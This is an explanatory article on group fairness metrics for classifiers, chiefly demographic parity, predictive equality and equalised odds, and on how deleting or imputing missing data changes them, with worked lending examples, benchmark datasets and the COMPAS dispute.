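# Demographic parity, predictive equality and equalised odds, and how the handling of missing data changes them

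## Classifiers, protected groups and missing values

A classifier is a statistical or machine-learning model that sorts cases into categories, usually two, using patterns learned from past cases. Banks use classifiers on loan applications, hospitals use them on patient records, and some US courts consult them when judging how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Because these predictions affect people's lives, researchers compare a classifier's results across protected groups, which are groups that share an attribute such as sex, race or age. The numbers they compare are called group fairness metrics. Demographic parity, predictive equality and equalised odds are among the most common, and each is calculated by counting people in a table of records. Real tables have missing values, so someone must decide how to handle incomplete records before counting, and that choice can change the result.

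### Predictions, outcomes and rates

For example, a lender might use a model to predict which applicants will repay. The true outcome is whether the applicant eventually repays (the positive outcome) or defaults (the negative one). The model uses the applicant's features, such as income, years in the current job and existing debts, to produce a score, here an estimated probability of repayment between 0 and 1. If the lender sets a cut-off of 0.6, everyone who scores 0.6 or more gets a positive prediction and a loan. A stricter lender could raise the cut-off to 0.7 and approve fewer people without changing the model's scores.

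Two possible predictions and two possible outcomes make four kinds of case, and a table that counts them is a confusion matrix. With invented numbers for 1,000 applicants in two groups, it might look like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (predicted to repay, repay) | 357 | 150 |
| False negatives (predicted to default, repay) | 63 | 50 |
| False positives (predicted to repay, default) | 54 | 40 |
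| True negatives (predicted to default, default) | 126 | 160 |
| All applicants | 600 | 400 |

These counts give four rates. The base rate is the share of a group whose true outcome is positive, 70% in group A (420 of 600) and 50% in group B (200 of 400). The selection rate is the share that gets the favourable prediction, 68.5% in A (411 of 600) and 47.5% in B (190 of 400). The true positive rate (TPR) is the model's approval rate among people who repay, 85% in A and 75% in B. The false positive rate (FPR) is its approval rate among people who default, 30% in A and 20% in B.

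The base rate and the selection rate are calculated over everyone in the group, the TPR only over the repayers, and the FPR only over the defaulters. If records go missing mainly among group B's repayers, B's measured TPR may therefore change a lot while its FPR barely changes.

A real lender could not fill in this whole table, because it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2020) showed that when past loan decisions depended on applicants' features, error rates and selection rates computed from past borrowers do not converge to the true rates for all applicants as the data grow. For now, we assume that the lender knows every outcome and every applicant's group, and that only feature values are missing.

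### Why values go missing, and for whom

The most familiar cause of missing values is people skipping questions about income or health, or giving up halfway through a long form. Other values are missing because nobody tried to collect them. A hospital may offer hundreds of tests, but a patient takes only a few, so a table with one column per test is largely empty. Fan (2026), in *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation*, puts the missing share as high as 80% for many items. Record linkage, which joins files from different offices, also creates missing values. If a record has no match in the second file, the columns from that file are empty. Linkage can also introduce errors. The compilers of one widely used dataset on criminal defendants matched court records by name and date of birth, and Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*,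 note that clerical errors and mismatches remain in it.

Any of these causes may affect some groups more than others. Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues point out in *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) that members of protected groups may withhold information they expect others to use against them, and that institutions may collect data on minorities less systematically. In an example from *Still More Shades of Null* (Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues, 2024), a woman who suspects wage discrimination may leave her current salary off a job application in the hope of a better offer. An applicant with a disability may prefer not to mention it.

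*Fairness without Imputation* (2021) also provides direct evidence from education, comparing missing values across groups in the High School Longitudinal Study, a survey of US students. Students from under-represented minorities had more missing values in every variable, and for one question about a parent's education the difference exceeded 15 percentage points. Boys had only one or two percentage points more missing values than girls. The size of the gap within a dataset can therefore depend heavily on which protected attribute defines the groups.

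### Rubin's three mechanisms

The harm from missing values depends on why they are missing. The standard vocabulary goes back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which examines when an analyst can safely ignore the process that caused the values to be missing. Statisticians now distinguish three such processes, or mechanisms. In what follows, X denotes the table as it would be with no values missing, X_obs the part the analyst can see, and R the pattern of missing values.

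Values are missing completely at random (MCAR) if their absence is independent of all the data, observed and unobserved. Formally, P(R | X) = P(R), where X is the full data and R records which values are missing. For example, a lender's scanner might occasionally jam and lose the page showing an applicant's income. The complete records are then a smaller random sample of all the records, so using only them makes the results less precise but does not bias them toward any group.

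Values are missing at random (MAR) if the probability that they are missing depends only on observed values: P(R | X) = P(R | X_obs). For example, income is MAR if applicants with few years in their job leave the income box empty more often, the lender knows everyone's years in the job, and among people with equal years, income doesn't affect whether they leave the box empty. The name is misleading because the blanks follow a clear pattern and are random only among people with the same observed values.

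Data are missing not at random (MNAR) if whether a value is missing still depends on unobserved values after accounting for the observed ones. This happens, for example, when low earners leave an income question blank because their earnings are low, and nothing else in the dataset explains who left it blank.

Whether data are MAR or MNAR depends partly on what the table contains. The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale that fails more often on soft surfaces. The data are MAR if someone has recorded the surface. The same reasoning applies to protected attributes. If women withhold their income more often than men, for reasons unrelated to its size, and the file includes sex, the data are MAR. Some lenders may remove the sex column to make their decisions fairer. The missing incomes then become MNAR if women's and men's incomes differ and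 no other column makes up for the lost information.

MCAR is a convenient assumption but implausible for most real data. An analyst can test for it, but no test on the observed data alone can separate MAR from MNAR, because the difference depends on the missing values themselves. Arif Khan and colleagues stress that several mechanisms often coexist in one table, and that they can change after training, when the model is used on new applicants. A change in which values are missing, or in why they are missing, is called a missingness shift.

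Whatever the mechanism behind the missing values, the person preparing the data has three broad options. The first is deletion, most often listwise deletion, which drops every record that has a missing value. The second is imputation, which keeps the record and replaces the missing value with an estimate, such as the column's average or the output of a separate predictive model. The third is to treat the fact that a value is missing as information, for instance by adding a missingness indicator, a column that records whether the value was missing.

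### Amputation and the benchmark datasets

Datasets with genuine missing values are poor for testing which missing-data option works best, because nobody knows the lost values or the mechanism that removed them. Hofert, Jackson and Hagenbuch (2024) call this somewhat paradoxical in *Bernoulli amputation*. To be able to compare results with the truth, researchers therefore start with complete data and delete values on purpose, which is called amputation.

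Schouten, Lugtig and Vink (2018), in *Generating missing values for simulation purposes*, describe the usual experiment in four steps. The researcher takes a complete dataset, removes some values, applies the method under study to the incomplete version, and compares the results with those from the original. Their own procedure for removing values, which they released as free software, starts with a choice of patterns, or sets of columns that go blank together. It assigns each record at random to one pattern, computes a weighted sum of the record's values, and converts that sum into a probability of losing the values in the pattern. The weights determine the mechanism, and if they are all zero, every record in a pattern runs the same risk and the result is MCAR. Nonzero weights only on columns that stay complete give MAR, while any nonzero weight on a column about to lose values gives MNAR.

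An experiment that deletes values to test a method shows how the method handles that kind of missingness, so the details of the deletion matter. Many researchers delete values one column at a time, which can miss the intended share of incomplete cases. Schouten and colleagues cite a study that aimed for 70% and ended up with 77%. They also warn that in data with weak correlations an intended MAR pattern can behave much like MCAR, so that a method passes because the test was easy. Arif Khan and colleagues criticise earlier fairness experiments for deleting values from randomly chosen rows, when real missing values tend to be concentrated in disadvantaged groups. In their own MAR scenarios, they removed more values from those groups wherever the samples were large enough.

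The data they damage are mostly the same few tables. In a survey of fairness research from 2014 to mid-2021, Fabris and colleagues found three datasets well ahead of the rest: Adult, with 118 uses, COMPAS with 81 and German credit with 35. Adult has 48,842 records from a 1994 US population survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the authorities scored in 2013 and 2014 with a commercial risk tool of that name, and shows whether police arrested them again within two years. German credit describes people who took loans from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975, and whether they paid every instalment on time. (Many studies use sex as the protected attribute in German credit, although one code in the file covers both single men and women who are or have been married, so nobody can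 reliably recover it.)

The amount of missing data in these tables depends on how they were prepared. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues counted 314 incomplete records among 7,214 in their version of COMPAS, about 4%. Fabris and colleagues put the missing values that users of the dataset must handle at 80%, while *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* (2023) treats COMPAS as complete and deletes values from it artificially. The figures presumably differ because each team kept different columns.

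Adult has drawn the heaviest criticism. It is old and poorly documented, and few institutions have any use for a prediction of who earned over $50,000 in 1994. The choice of threshold is a more serious problem. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, calculated that $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of individual incomes at the time, but at the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. The large majority of Black and female records are therefore negatives, and an ordinary model is more accurate for these groups (91.4% and 92.7%) than overall (85%), whereas audits of other data often find the reverse. When Ding and colleagues rebuilt the data from census sources and varied the threshold between $6,000 and $70,000, both accuracy and the differences between groups changed substantially. They offered newer census data as a replacement. Much of the experimental work on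 missing values and fairness nevertheless uses Adult and COMPAS, and the size of an effect in Adult is a weak guide to its size in other datasets.

Adult is useful here because some of its missing values are real. About 7.4% of its records are incomplete, and these are not a random sample. *FairPrep* (2019) reports that married people make up the vast majority of the complete records, while the most common status among the incomplete ones is never married. Dropping the incomplete records therefore leaves a somewhat different population.

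### A changed model or a changed measurement

Suppose that 50 of group B's 200 repayers in the lender example have no income on file. The model filled in a standard figure for their income, approved 20 of them and refused 30. An auditor who uses only complete records, as auditors often do, sees 150 repayers in group B, of whom the model approved 130, and reports a TPR of 86.7%. Group A has no missing incomes, so its TPR is still 85%. Leaving out the incomplete records has turned group B's ten-point disadvantage into a slight lead, although the model's decisions are the same.

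Now suppose there is no auditor, and the lender itself drops the incomplete records before training a new model. If only those 50 repayers had missing incomes, group B's base rate in the training data falls from 50% to 43% (150 of 350). The new model may well learn to give lower scores to people who resemble those repayers, and some who would have got a loan will no longer get one.

The handling of missing values can change the model or only the measurement of it, and deleting the same records can do either. A practical test is whether any applicant could receive a different decision as a result. The way a lender fills in a new applicant's missing income is part of the model, since the filled-in figure feeds the score. An auditor's choice of which records to count affects only the measurement, because it doesn't change any applicant's decision.

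Zhang and Long (2021), in *Assessing Fairness in the Presence of Missing Data*, formalise the measurement problem by separating the complete-case domain, the distribution of records with nothing missing, from the complete-data domain, the distribution of all records as they would look if every value were known. The two are the same under MCAR but can differ under MAR or MNAR. A model that treats groups alike in the complete-case domain may then not do so in the complete-data domain, which describes the people the lender will deal with.

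When a study deletes incomplete records or imputes missing values in both the training and test data, a change in its metrics might come from either. Amputation, the deliberate removal of values from a complete dataset, lets an experimenter separate the two effects because the original values are still available. The experimenter can train one model on the amputated data and another on the originals, then test both on the same complete test set. Any difference between their results comes from the training data.

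## Defining and computing the fairness metrics

Studies that use the same name for a fairness metric do not always calculate the same number, so one needs the exact definition to tell whether a way of handling missing data has changed the metric. Demographic parity compares selection rates across groups, equal opportunity compares true positive rates (TPRs), predictive equality compares false positive rates (FPRs), and equalised odds compares both TPRs and FPRs.

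### A lender with 2,000 applicants

Suppose a lender gets 1,000 applications from group A, the privileged group, and 1,000 from group B. The base rate is 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B, so 500 applicants in A and 300 in B would repay. The model has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in group A, and a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.1 in group B.

Multiplication gives the counts. In group A the model approves 0.8 × 500 = 400 repayers and 0.2 × 500 = 100 defaulters. In group B it approves 0.7 × 300 = 210 repayers and 0.1 × 700 = 70 defaulters. Everyone else gets a refusal, which completes both confusion matrices:

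| | A: approved | A: refused | B: approved | B: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 400 | 100 | 210 | 90 |
| Would default | 100 | 400 | 70 | 630 |
| All applicants | 500 | 500 | 280 | 720 |

The selection rate is therefore 0.50 in group A (500 of 1,000) and 0.28 in group B (280 of 1,000). There is also a formula that needs no counts:

selection rate = TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate)

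For group B this is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.28. The formula is useful when a paper reports error rates but no confusion matrix. It also means that deleting or filling in records can change a selection rate through the measured base rate or either of the two error rates.

### Demographic parity

The simplest complaint group B could make is that the lender approves fewer of its members. Demographic parity, which some researchers call statistical parity, answers that complaint by requiring equal selection rates:

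P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Here Ŷ is the model's prediction (1 if positive, 0 if negative), G is the applicant's group, and the bar means "given that". The condition does not include the true outcome. The lender's demographic parity gap is 0.50 − 0.28 = 0.22.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) extends demographic parity to more than two outcomes and to classifiers that decide partly at random. It takes the absolute difference between the two groups' probabilities of each outcome, adds up these differences and halves the sum. A classifier satisfies parity "up to bias ε" if the result is at most ε. With only two outcomes, the result is the absolute difference in selection rates, so the lender satisfies parity up to a bias of 0.22.

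Dwork and colleagues see some merit in demographic parity. Removing the race column from a dataset often achieves little, because other columns, such as the postcode, may reveal race. Demographic parity depends only on the decisions, so it detects unequal treatment whichever column caused it. But their main point is that parity is not enough, because selection rates can match when the result is plainly unfair. For example, a firm that expects an audit of its hiring may interview plenty of minority candidates without trying to choose the best ones. If those candidates then do badly, the firm can cite their results as a reason to discriminate later. In another example, the most talented members of one group go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while everyone else does the reverse. An employer that recruits from finance without knowing this will pick the less talented members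 of the first group, even if it selects from both groups at equal rates.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises an objection that is more damaging for lenders. A perfect model would approve exactly the people who repay, 50% of group A and 30% of group B. Its demographic parity gap would be 0.20, only slightly smaller than the actual model's 0.22. To close the gap, the lender would have to refuse some of A's repayers or approve some of B's defaulters. Hardt and colleagues also point out that a model can reach parity by choosing well in one group and badly in the other, and that this can happen without bad intent when the training data contain few members of the second group. Deleting incomplete records can cause that shortage.

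(The metric is older than either paper. Hardt and colleagues cite work by Calders and others from 2009 among the earlier uses.)

A weaker version, conditional statistical parity, requires equal selection rates only among people who match on some factors the decision-maker considers legitimate. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, give the example of detaining black and white defendants at equal rates if they have the same number of prior convictions. Incomplete data can make this harder to check, because an auditor must know the number of prior convictions for every defendant, while plain demographic parity needs only the decision and the group.

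### Equal opportunity and equalised odds

Group B has a more specific grievance. The lender refuses 90 of its 300 repayers, or 30%, but only 20% of A's. Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity for complaints of this kind. It requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Y is the true outcome, with 1 for repayment. The lender's gap is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.10.

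Their stricter condition, equalised odds, requires the same equality among defaulters as well:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for both y = 1 and y = 0

Under equalised odds, once we know whether someone will repay, their group gives us no further information about the model's decision. The gap in false positive rate (FPR) is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.10, the same size as the gap in true positive rate (TPR), so the equalised odds gap (the larger of the two absolute gaps) is also 0.10.

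A perfect model satisfies equalised odds whatever the base rates. A model that predicts well only for the majority will usually violate it, and the remedy is often to collect features that predict better for everyone else. Hardt and colleagues argue that this shifts the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the lender, which can improve them. That makes the metric attractive when one group's records have many missing values. If the model predicts less well for group B because many of B's incomes are missing, it is likely to violate equalised odds.

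A model can satisfy equalised odds without being useful. A lender that approves every applicant, or refuses every applicant, satisfies both equalised odds and demographic parity exactly. A smaller gap in any of these metrics after a change to the data therefore means little unless the model's accuracy is also reported.

Hardt and colleagues call their metrics oblivious because an auditor can calculate them from the predictions, outcomes and groups, without looking at any features. A missing income therefore does not prevent the calculation as long as the model still produced a prediction for that applicant. However, an auditor cannot tell from the metrics why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations with different causes can have identical metrics, even though one seems fair and the other does not.

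The gap also depends on where the lender sets the cut-off. If repayers' scores have the same distribution in both groups, and defaulters' scores do too, the score itself satisfies equalised odds, and so does every cut-off. Real scores rarely meet this condition exactly, so a gap published for one cut-off could well be different at another.

### Predictive equality and disparate mistreatment

Predictive equality comes from the debate over bail. Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied algorithms that help US judges decide whether to detain a defendant before trial. In their notation a positive outcome is a violent crime that the defendant would commit if released, and a positive decision is detention. Predictive equality requires that, among defendants who would not commit such a crime, each group faces the same detention rate:

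P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

Predictive equality responds to a complaint about the COMPAS risk scores. Among defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend, black people were more than twice as likely as white people to be labelled high-risk.

The same formula gives the lender a predictive equality gap of 0.10, but the gap has a different meaning here. A false positive in lending is a defaulter who gets a loan. Group A's defaulters get loans twice as often as group B's, so these errors favour group A. In bail, a false positive is someone jailed who would have done no harm, and a positive gap would mean that the privileged group is wrongly jailed at a higher rate. Readers cannot tell from an FPR gap of 0.10 which group is worse off unless they know what a positive prediction does to people.

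Around the same time as Hardt and colleagues, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) defined closely related conditions using error rates in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*. They say that a system shows disparate mistreatment if its error rates differ between groups, and they allow several error rates. One is the false negative rate, the share of truly positive people who get a negative prediction. It equals 1 − TPR, so equal false negative rates are equivalent to equal opportunity. Equal false positive rates are predictive equality, and equality of both rates is equalised odds.

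A hypothetical police classifier shows why comparing selection rates is not enough. It decides whether to stop six pedestrians, three men and three women, on suspicion of carrying a weapon. It stops two men, both armed, and does not stop the third, who is unarmed. It also stops two women, one armed and one unarmed, and does not stop the third, who is armed. Demographic parity holds because the classifier stops two of the three people in each group, but the false positive rate is 0 for men and 1 for women.

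Zafar and colleagues also include the overall error rate, the share of all predictions that are wrong. For the lender, this is 20% in group A (200 of 1,000) and 16% in group B (160 of 1,000). The model is more accurate for B, even though it refuses B's repayers more often, because B has many more defaulters and the model correctly refuses 90% of them. Comparing accuracy across groups is therefore a poor substitute for comparing TPRs or FPRs. If deletion changes the base rates, accuracy can also change even when the TPRs and FPRs stay the same.

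### Differences, ratios and signs

The figures so far are differences. Dividing group B's rate by group A's gives a ratio instead, and equality is then 1 rather than 0:

| | Group A | Group B | Difference (A − B) | Ratio (B ÷ A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.875 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

A and B differ by the same amount in TPR and FPR, but B's TPR is seven-eighths of A's while its FPR is half of A's. The same difference gives a ratio further from 1 when the rates are smaller.

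The choice between a difference and a ratio matters when a study applies a threshold. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) uses two thresholds that are common in fairness research, treating a difference in selection rates below 0.1 as broadly acceptable and a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of trouble. The two can give opposite results. A lender that approves 5% of one group and 2% of the other passes on the difference (0.03) but fails on the ratio (0.4). One that approves 90% and 75% fails on the difference (0.15) but passes on the ratio (0.83).

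Ratios also depend on which decision counts as positive. If the second of those lenders compared refusals instead, its rates would be 10% and 25%, and one group's rate would be 0.4 times the other's. The difference would still be 0.15, with the sign reversed. Narla's study uses both codings. One of its models predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam, so a ratio well below 1 means that minority students are less likely to be predicted to pass. Its two lending models predict default, so a ratio above 1 means that the disadvantaged group is more likely to be predicted to default.

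The choice of which outcome to code as positive also determines what each gap is called. Suppose the lender with 2,000 applicants codes default as positive. A repayer whom the model refuses is now a false positive, and the FPRs are 0.2 in group A and 0.3 in group B. The equal opportunity gap of 0.10 becomes a predictive equality gap of −0.10, and the old predictive equality gap becomes an equal opportunity gap, also with its sign reversed. The equalised odds gap depends on both and stays at 0.10.

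The sign of a fairness gap depends on the order of subtraction, which varies between sources. *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques* (Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel, 2026) subtracts the unprivileged group's rate from the privileged group's, so a negative selection-rate gap means that the model favours the unprivileged group. AIF360, a widely used fairness toolkit, subtracts in the opposite order. Some studies avoid the issue by reporting absolute values, but these don't show which group is favoured. If filling in missing values moved a gap from 0.05 to −0.05, the advantage would have passed from one group to the other, but the absolute gap would be unchanged. Averaging signed gaps over repeated runs can also hide unfairness, because large gaps in opposite directions can average out to nearly zero.

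With more than two groups, the analyst must choose which ones to compare. Narla takes the difference between the highest and lowest group selection rates, but calculates ratios for a pair of groups fixed in advance, such as minority and majority law students. The highest-minus-lowest difference is never negative, and it can come from a different pair each time it is calculated. One of the two rates may also come from a very small group, whose rate varies widely by chance.

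Equalised odds can also be confusing because it has to combine two gaps into one number. The lender's two absolute gaps are both 0.10, so the larger gap and the mean are both 0.10, and the sum is 0.20. If group B's FPR were 0.2, like A's, the FPR gap would be zero, the larger gap would still be 0.10, and the mean would fall to 0.05. Fairlearn, another popular toolkit, reports the larger gap by default. AIF360's "average odds difference" is the mean of the signed gaps, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. If group B's FPR were 0.3, the gaps would be 0.10 and −0.10, and their mean would be zero.

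The abbreviation "EO" also makes studies harder to compare, because Bhatti and colleagues use it for equal opportunity and other researchers use it for equalised odds. Both gaps are 0.10 for this lender, so a reader could not spot the mix-up from the value alone. When the equalised odds gap is defined as the larger of the absolute gaps in true and false positive rates, it is never smaller than the absolute equal opportunity gap. A reader who confuses the two metrics may therefore conclude that one method of handling missing data is fairer than another when the studies only measured different things.

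### The four-fifths rule

The 0.8 threshold for ratios comes from US employment law. An employer's practice has an adverse or disparate impact if it looks neutral but falls more heavily on one group, as a strength test might on women. In 1978, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies issued guidelines for spotting this. Under their rule of thumb, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The 2,000-applicant lender's ratio is 0.56. An employer with the same figures would have to select at least 400 people from group B, 120 more than the lender does, to reach four-fifths of A's rate.

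Researchers often apply the rule more rigidly than the guidelines require. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice, and a larger one may not count if it is based on very few people. The guidelines also cover one kind of missing data. If an employer has kept no records of its selection rates by group and employs fewer members of a group than the labour market would suggest, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the lack of records. The rule applies only to employment. Narla notes that the US law against discrimination in lending does not adopt it, so a credit model with a ratio of 0.79 falls below a threshold that researchers use by convention but is not necessarily unlawful.

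The rule's legal future is doubtful. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026), lawyers in the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines, although still in effect, are unconstitutional because they provide for liability based on unequal effects alone, regardless of the employer's likely intent. The EEOC has since sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review gives projected dates of November 2026 for the final rule rescinding the guidelines and January 2027 for it to take effect. Other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines afterwards. Employers could also still face disparate-impact claims, since the grounds for those claims are in the statute, according to Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform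 Guidelines* (2026).

### Lending, hiring, bail and medicine

The choice of metric depends on whom a mistake harms and how reliable the recorded outcomes are. In lending, Zafar and colleagues favour equal false negative rates (equal opportunity), so that creditworthy people in one group are not refused more often than those in another. Predictive equality is harder to defend here as a protection for applicants. A false positive gives the applicant a loan, which is usually welcome at first, but default can leave them worse off than a refusal would have. The lender loses money either way. However, if a bank lends to group A's risky applicants but not to group B's, B's applicants have some reason to object, and only comparing FPRs will reveal the difference in treatment.

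Hiring raises the problem of untrustworthy outcomes. A model that learns from past hiring decisions has no record of who would have done the job well, only of whom a manager chose. If managers were prejudiced, a "true positive" may be nothing more than agreement with the prejudice, and equal TPRs would be little comfort. Zafar and colleagues think selection rates are more appealing in this situation because they do not depend on the recorded outcomes. (They raise the same worry about past loan approvals, so their case for equal opportunity in lending holds only where the lender records repayment and not just its own earlier decisions.)

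Where good outcome data exist, they warn instead that forcing equal selection rates can discriminate against qualified candidates. They cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 US Supreme Court case about a promotion exam for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. White candidates had done better, and the city threw out the results for fear of a disparate-impact claim. The court ruled that this was illegal because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim.

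The argument for predictive equality is clearest in bail decisions. A false positive means a harmless person is jailed, and Zafar and colleagues cite the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A false negative means a released defendant commits a violent crime, so most of the harm falls on someone else. Equal opportunity, calculated with detention as the positive decision, would require equal detention rates across races among defendants who would go on to offend. That is a legitimate goal, but it does not address the complaint about COMPAS. Corbett-Davies and colleagues add that the safest policy satisfying predictive equality generally needs a different risk cut-off for each race, which many people would also find unfair.

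In medicine, the same prediction can help or harm a patient depending on what follows. If a positive result leads to a cheap and harmless check-up, the patients who lose out are the sick ones the model misses, and equal opportunity seems the natural choice. If it leads to a costly or risky treatment, false positives matter more. For such cases Zafar and colleagues suggest comparing false discovery rates, the share of positive predictions that are wrong. Comparing false discovery rates instead of false positive rates can reverse which group appears worse off. Suppose the lender's table described patients instead, with "would repay" meaning a patient has the disease and "approved" meaning the hospital treats them. The hospital would treat 20% of the healthy people in group A and only 10% of those in group B, so B would seem better protected from needless treatment. Among the patients it treats,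 however, 25% of group B (70 of 280) would be healthy, against 20% of group A (100 of 500).

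## Which metrics can hold together, and at what cost

A lender that closes one fairness gap will usually change another, because a group's base rate, true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) together determine its selection rate. One equation links the gaps and shows which can be zero at the same time.

### One equation for three gaps

The lender with 2,000 applicants approves 50% of group A and 28% of group B, a gap of 0.22. If the model had the same TPR and FPR for group A as for group B, it would approve 70% of A's repayers and 10% of A's defaulters. Half of group A repays, so its selection rate would be 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.40. The differences in TPR and FPR therefore account for 0.10 of the gap (0.50 − 0.40), and the difference in base rates accounts for the other 0.12 (0.40 − 0.28).

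The same steps work for any two groups:

demographic parity gap = (A's base rate × TPR gap) + ((1 − A's base rate) × FPR gap) + (base-rate difference × (B's TPR − B's FPR))

The base-rate difference is A's base rate minus B's. For the lender, the three terms are 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which add up to 0.22. More than half of the gap would therefore remain even if the model had the same TPR and FPR in both groups. (One can also start from group B's base rate, in which case the terms are 0.03, 0.07 and 0.12. The total is the same, but the shares of the TPR and FPR gaps depend on the starting point.)

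If the base rates are equal, the third term disappears and the demographic parity gap is a weighted average of the other two gaps. Bhatti and colleagues derive this special case in an appendix, after finding similar results on all three metrics. This only partly explains the similarity, because base rates in their data are not all equal. Based on the percentiles that Ding and colleagues calculated, about 11% of women in the Adult data earned more than $50,000, compared with 24% of everyone.

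If an auditor's deletions lowered group B's measured base rate from 0.30 to 0.25 but left its TPR and FPR unchanged, the lender's demographic parity gap would rise from 0.22 to 0.25.

### Demographic parity and equalised odds

Suppose the lender achieves equalised odds, with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups. The first two terms are then zero, but the third is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The selection rates are 50% and 38%. The remaining gap can only disappear if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, and in the second case the model approves defaulters as readily as repayers. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, prove this and illustrate it with an invented mortgage bank. A third of its experienced workers repay on time, but only a tenth of its young workers do. The bank has three possible classifiers:

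| Classifier | Selection rate (experienced / young) | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| Second | 43% / 34% | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% |
| Third | 30% / 30% | 70% / 70% | 10% / 26% |

The first classifier satisfies every metric but is no better than chance. The second satisfies equalised odds, and the third satisfies demographic parity and equal opportunity. An informative classifier can satisfy two of demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality, but not all three when base rates differ.

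This matters for auditors who check only selection rates because they don't know the true outcomes. Bargh and colleagues point to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose assessment framework calls for a comparison equivalent to demographic parity when an organisation uses profiling to choose people for investigation. If the groups' base rates differ and the profiling is informative, passing that check means the error rates are unequal. Bargh and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine base rates first.

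The equation also gives a lower limit on unfairness. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that the absolute demographic parity gap and the absolute equalised odds gap must add up to at least the base-rate difference times TPR − FPR, which measures how well a classifier tells positives from negatives. For the lender, the limit is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, while its actual gaps add up to 0.22 + 0.10 = 0.32, so in principle it could be much fairer without becoming less informative. In the paper's tests on Adult, COMPAS and newer census data from California, most existing methods for removing group information from features also left gaps well above the limit.

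### Equal predictive value and the COMPAS dispute

Judges and loan officers see predictions before outcomes, so they may want a prediction to mean the same thing in every group. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive predictions that are correct, or 1 minus the false discovery rate. It is 80% in the lender's group A and 75% in group B. Predictive parity requires equal PPVs. Calibration applies a similar idea to scores. Of the people in each group who score 0.7, for example, 70% should turn out positive.

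These ideas were central to the dispute over COMPAS. In 2016, the US investigative news organisation ProPublica called the tool biased against black defendants. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), which argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, explains that ProPublica treated scores of 1 to 4 as low risk and 5 to 10 as high risk. By ProPublica's count, among defendants who were not rearrested, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. Corbett-Davies and colleagues put the ratio above two. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its scores satisfied predictive parity, and other researchers showed that the scores were calibrated.

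Both sides' calculations were right, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained why. With p for the base rate, her formula is:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The formula for the FPR follows from counting. True positives make up TPR × p of the group, and there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive. Multiplying the two and dividing by the share of negatives, 1 − p, gives the FPR. For the lender's group B, this gives 0.3/0.7 × 0.25/0.75 × 0.7 = 0.10, which matches the group's FPR. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both the same TPR and the same FPR, unless the classifier makes no false positives or no true positives.

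Among the 6,150 defendants in the data Chouldechova used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and TPR had been equal, the formula would make the FPR about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was higher, partly because COMPAS also had a higher TPR for black defendants. Some critics blamed ProPublica's cut-off and preferred a higher one, but Chouldechova found a substantial imbalance at the higher cut-off too.

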